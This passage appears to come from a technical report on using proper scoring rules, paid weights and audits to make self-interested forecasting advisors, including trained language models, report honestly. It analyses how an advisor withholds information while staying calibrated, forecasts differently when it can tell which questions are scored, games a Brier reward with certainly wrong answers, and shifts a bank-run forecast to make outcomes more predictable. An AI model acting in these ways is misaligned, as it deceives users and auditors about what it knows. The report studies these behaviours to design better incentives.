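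If the advisor can tell which questions will be scored, it can be truthful on those and vague on the rest. The auditor should therefore let it answer every question before choosing which ones to score. When payment depends on the score, scoring a random tenth of the questions at ten times the weight gives a risk-neutral advisor the same incentive as scoring all of them (own reasoning).

An auditor can choose the questions without knowing how predictable their answers are. An honest advisor will miss the minimum sharpness if the questions are hard, just as it will if its data feed is bad, so the auditor still has to guess where to set that minimum.

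### Paying by the score

An auditor who pays the advisor according to its score does not have to make that guess. Suppose that in each case the advisor receives some gain from the user's decision, minus $w$ times its Brier loss. (The auditor can add a constant so that the advisor never has to pay a fine.) Because more refined forecasts never score worse on average (section 3), the payment favours disclosure whatever the best possible score is. Whether the payment is enough depends on the size of $w$ relative to the advisor's stake in the decision.

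Suppose an advisor knows that the chance of an event is 5% in 70% of cases and 95% in the other 30%. It gains 1 whenever its forecast is at least 50%, perhaps because the user then buys something. If it tells the truth, it gains an average of 0.3 per case. If it instead announces 50% for all the 95% cases and an equal number of 5% cases, it stays calibrated and doubles its average gain to 0.6, much as the platform in section 4 doubled its sales.

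Each merged forecast is 45 percentage points away from what the advisor knows, and 60% of cases are merged, so the expected Brier score rises by $0.6 \times 0.45^2 = 0.1215$. Merging gains 0.3 and costs $0.1215w$. Truth therefore wins once

$$w > \frac{0.3}{0.1215} \approx 2.47.$$

Below that weight, the advisor's best calibrated policy is to merge as many cases as it can, and above it, to merge none (own calculations).

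The figure assumes that a calibration test keeps the advisor calibrated. Without that test, if users believed what they read, the advisor could announce 50% in every 5% case. The table compares the three policies (own calculations).

| Policy | Forecasts reaching 50% | Brier score | Payoff, $w=1$ | Payoff, $w=3$ | Payoff, $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 30% | 0.048 | 0.253 | 0.158 | 0.063 |
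| Merges cases and stays calibrated | 60% | 0.169 | 0.431 | 0.093 | −0.245 |
| Announces 50% in every 5% case | 100% | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.432 | 0.054 |

The advisor gains from exaggerating unless $w$ exceeds 4.94. With the calibration test, the auditor needs half that weight, because the payment then has to deter only merging.

These weights are large. If each sale earns the advisor's owner \$100, then with a weight of 2.47, the payment for a single forecast varies by up to \$247 between the best and worst scores.

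An auditor can't tell from the score whether the payment is working, since an advisor that scores 0.169 may be withholding information or may know no better. Changing the weight $w$ can help. When $w$ rises past 2.47, the advisor's resolution jumps from 0.049 to 0.170 (own calculation). If a higher payment makes forecasts more informative while the advisor's inputs stay the same, the advisor could have done better before, but it may have been either withholding information or not trying.

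### Cases close to the threshold

In the first example the advisor is never in doubt, so merging cases moves each forecast a long way from the advisor's own probability. Suppose instead that its probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it again gains 1 whenever the forecast reaches 50%. Its best calibrated policy is to merge all cases with probabilities within some distance $d$ of 50% and announce exactly 50% for them.

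To find $d$, consider widening the band slightly on both sides. Each extra case below 50% now earns the advisor 1. To keep the average at 50%, the advisor must also add a case from above, and each of the two adds $d^2$ to the Brier loss. Widening therefore stops when $2wd^2 = 1$, which gives

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2w}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the harm to a user who picks the more likely outcome and loses 0.5 for each wrong choice (own calculations).

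| Weight $w$ | Cases announced as 50% | Resolution lost (out of 0.083) | User's extra average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 25% to 75% | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 40% to 60% | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 45% to 55% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

No weight on the squared penalty ends the withholding. For a case at 49.9%, the advisor barely has to move the forecast to change the decision, so the penalty is tiny, while the gain is still 1. As the weight rises, the resolution lost falls quickly, but the user's loss falls more slowly, because all the information still withheld bears on the decision the advisor wants to influence.

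This kind of withholding leaves a visible pattern in the forecasts. At a weight of 50, a fifth of them are exactly 50% and none of the others fall between 40% and 60%. An auditor could see that gap without waiting for outcomes. An advisor that rounds out of habit would leave gaps all along the scale, while this one leaves a gap only where its own gain changes (own reasoning).

### Paying for effort

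Payment also affects how hard an advisor works to find things out. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who must forecast tomorrow's toss of a biased coin. The expert knows nothing about the bias at first but can toss the coin as often as it likes today, at a cost of $c$ per toss. Every proper score rewards the expert for honestly reporting what it has learned, but some scores give it a stronger incentive to learn more.

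After $n$ tosses of a coin with bias $p$, one more toss lowers the expected Brier loss by about $p(1-p)/n^2$. The expert stops when that improvement, multiplied by $w$, is worth less than $c$. For the Brier score, their general formula gives

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,w}{c}}.$$

If $w$ is 10,000 times $c$ and the coin is fair, the expert tosses it about 50 times and has a typical error of 7 percentage points. To halve that error, the auditor would have to pay 16 times as much (own calculations).

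Neyman and colleagues also derive the score that minimises the expert's average error for a given expected payment. When each toss costs little, the average error is about 3% higher with the logarithmic score than with the best score, about 10% higher with the Brier score and about 17% higher with the spherical score. Switching from the Brier score to the best one reduces the average error about as much as raising the payment by half (own calculation). If large errors matter more than small ones, the ranking changes and the Brier score is close to the best.

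*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) instead caps the payment, and the expert chooses only whether to make an effort. The best score is then a bet on which side of the prior average the answer lies. If the prior is 50%, the auditor pays a fixed amount for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. An expert whose research would move its forecast from 50% to either 45% or 55% gains 0.05 from this bet, but only 0.0025 from a Brier score with the same maximum payment (own calculation). The paper shows that the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, can be arbitrarily far from the best, but is within a constant factor of the best score that works without knowledge of the prior.

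Neither study gives the expert an outside stake, but the bet also discourages withholding by an advisor who has one, if the auditor places it at the user's threshold. In the first example above, rewarding correct calls makes truth the best policy once $w$ exceeds 1.11, compared with 2.47 for the Brier score. In the second, the merged band extends only $1/(2w)$ below the threshold, or 1 percentage point instead of 10 at a weight of 50 (own calculations). However, the bet gives no extra reward for distinguishing 55% from 95%, so an advisor could merge those forecasts without lowering its score. An auditor who uses the bet should also give some weight to a strictly proper score.

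### When the auditor doesn't know the stake

All these weights are multiples of the advisor's stake, which an auditor may not know. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) starts with the easier case of a known stake. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain looks likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor books it. Boutilier pays the forecaster by a proper score and subtracts the benefit whenever the mayor chooses the hall, so the forecaster's total payoff is just the proper score. He proves that a payment makes truth the best report for every belief only if it has this form.

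In the first example, the auditor would deduct 1 whenever the forecast reached 50%, and any positive weight would then be enough. The advisor may object because it loses the benefit it would otherwise have had. Boutilier shows that if the advisor is free to walk away, the payment must make up for this loss.

If the auditor's estimate of the stake is wrong, the advisor's remaining incentive to misreport is only as large as the error. The penalty for a report that is off by $d$ is $wd^2$, so with an error of at most $\delta$ the advisor will move its forecast by at most $\sqrt{\delta/w}$, which agrees with Boutilier's bound. For an error of 0.1 and a weight of 10, the limit is 10 percentage points (own calculation). Boutilier suggests making the penalties steepest near the thresholds where the decision changes, since misreports elsewhere don't harm the user.

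He also suggests that the user could act at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with the forecast. Suppose this probability follows a logistic curve, so the user acts 12% of the time at a forecast of 40%, half the time at 50% and 88% of the time at 60%. A small change in the forecast then gains the advisor little. If a calibration test is also in force, a weight of 19.3 makes full disclosure the advisor's best policy in the second example. With a sharp threshold and the same weight, the advisor would merge everything from 34% to 66%. The user loses an average of 0.004 per case to the randomness, less than the 0.013 lost to that merging (own calculations). The user must really be willing to act against a forecast, though, and without the calibration test the advisor still exaggerates somewhat.

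An advisor may also care about the outcome itself, for instance if it holds shares in the company it forecasts. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that the quadratic score guarantees truthful reports only from a forecaster that is risk-neutral and values money equally whatever happens. A risk-averse forecaster does better by moving its reports towards 50%, which makes its payment vary less. Raising the weight could then make the forecasts look vaguer, though relabelling would recover the information if different beliefs still led to different reports (own reasoning).

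### Whether a trained model values its score

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to paying a human expert is using the score as a reward in training. Turtel and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, the model from the delegation game in section 8. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training raised the probability of those that scored better than the average of the eight. They repeated this with five proper scores and tested the results on 965 new questions. Always forecasting the base rate of those questions would score 0.204 (own calculation).

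| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error (average absolute difference) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, but they produced different forecasters, even though in theory they all favour the same honest report. The reward concentrated around 50% did worst on calibration and the Brier score, which suggests that an auditor who puts all the penalties near one threshold may get worse forecasts. These differences are uncertain because the main comparison used only one training run per reward.

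Some of the improvement comes from better calibration, which an auditor could have achieved by relabelling the forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing training on a proper score with a separate recalibration step, using the same data and computing power. That comparison would help show how much new information the training brings out.

The model in this experiment had no incentive to give a vague forecast. The results show that training on a score can improve forecasts, but they don't show that the finished model would give up some other goal for a better score, particularly if it could detect that it wasn't being scored. If a developer trains a model for user engagement as well as accuracy, $w$ is the relative weight of the two rewards, and an outside auditor may be unable to see it, let alone set it. Technical details of training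 can matter too. Turtel and colleagues left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour because it would have made the model trade forecast quality against staying close to that behaviour.

A high weight can also backfire if the model chooses what it forecasts. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models that write an answer and a confidence in it. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. The paper therefore adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right, stated honestly, then earns an expected

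$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

so the model does best by giving its most probable answer. If the Brier part had a weight of 2.5, a certainly wrong answer would earn more than any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right (own calculation). The developer can avoid this by fixing the question before the model forecasts.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Proper scores assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption often fails when people act on an advisor's forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high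 probability withdraw their money. The researchers call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, and show that the forecast with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point.

In a simple version, announcing 30% leads to a 30% chance of a run, and each extra 10 points in the announcement adds 3 points to the chance. Announcing 30% is honest and has an expected Brier score of 0.210. Announcing 15% lowers the chance to 25.5%, so the forecast is 10.5 points too low, but the expected score improves to 0.201 (own calculation) because the system has made the outcome more predictable.

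A larger $w$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the penalty for the error and the reward for predictability equally, so 15% remains the best announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other proper scores can make the error as small as the auditor likes for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited. No score can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

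The user's decision can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If a bank rejects every applicant to whom the advisor gives a high chance of default, the advisor can exaggerate those risks without being caught. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to choose actions partly at random so that each has some chance of being tried. The bank would then have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. If it lent to 1% of them and multiplied the advisor's scores on those loans by 100 to keep the incentive the same, a Brier loss of 0.25 would count as 25 (own calculation), and the advisor's total score would depend mostly on which applicants the bank happened to pick.
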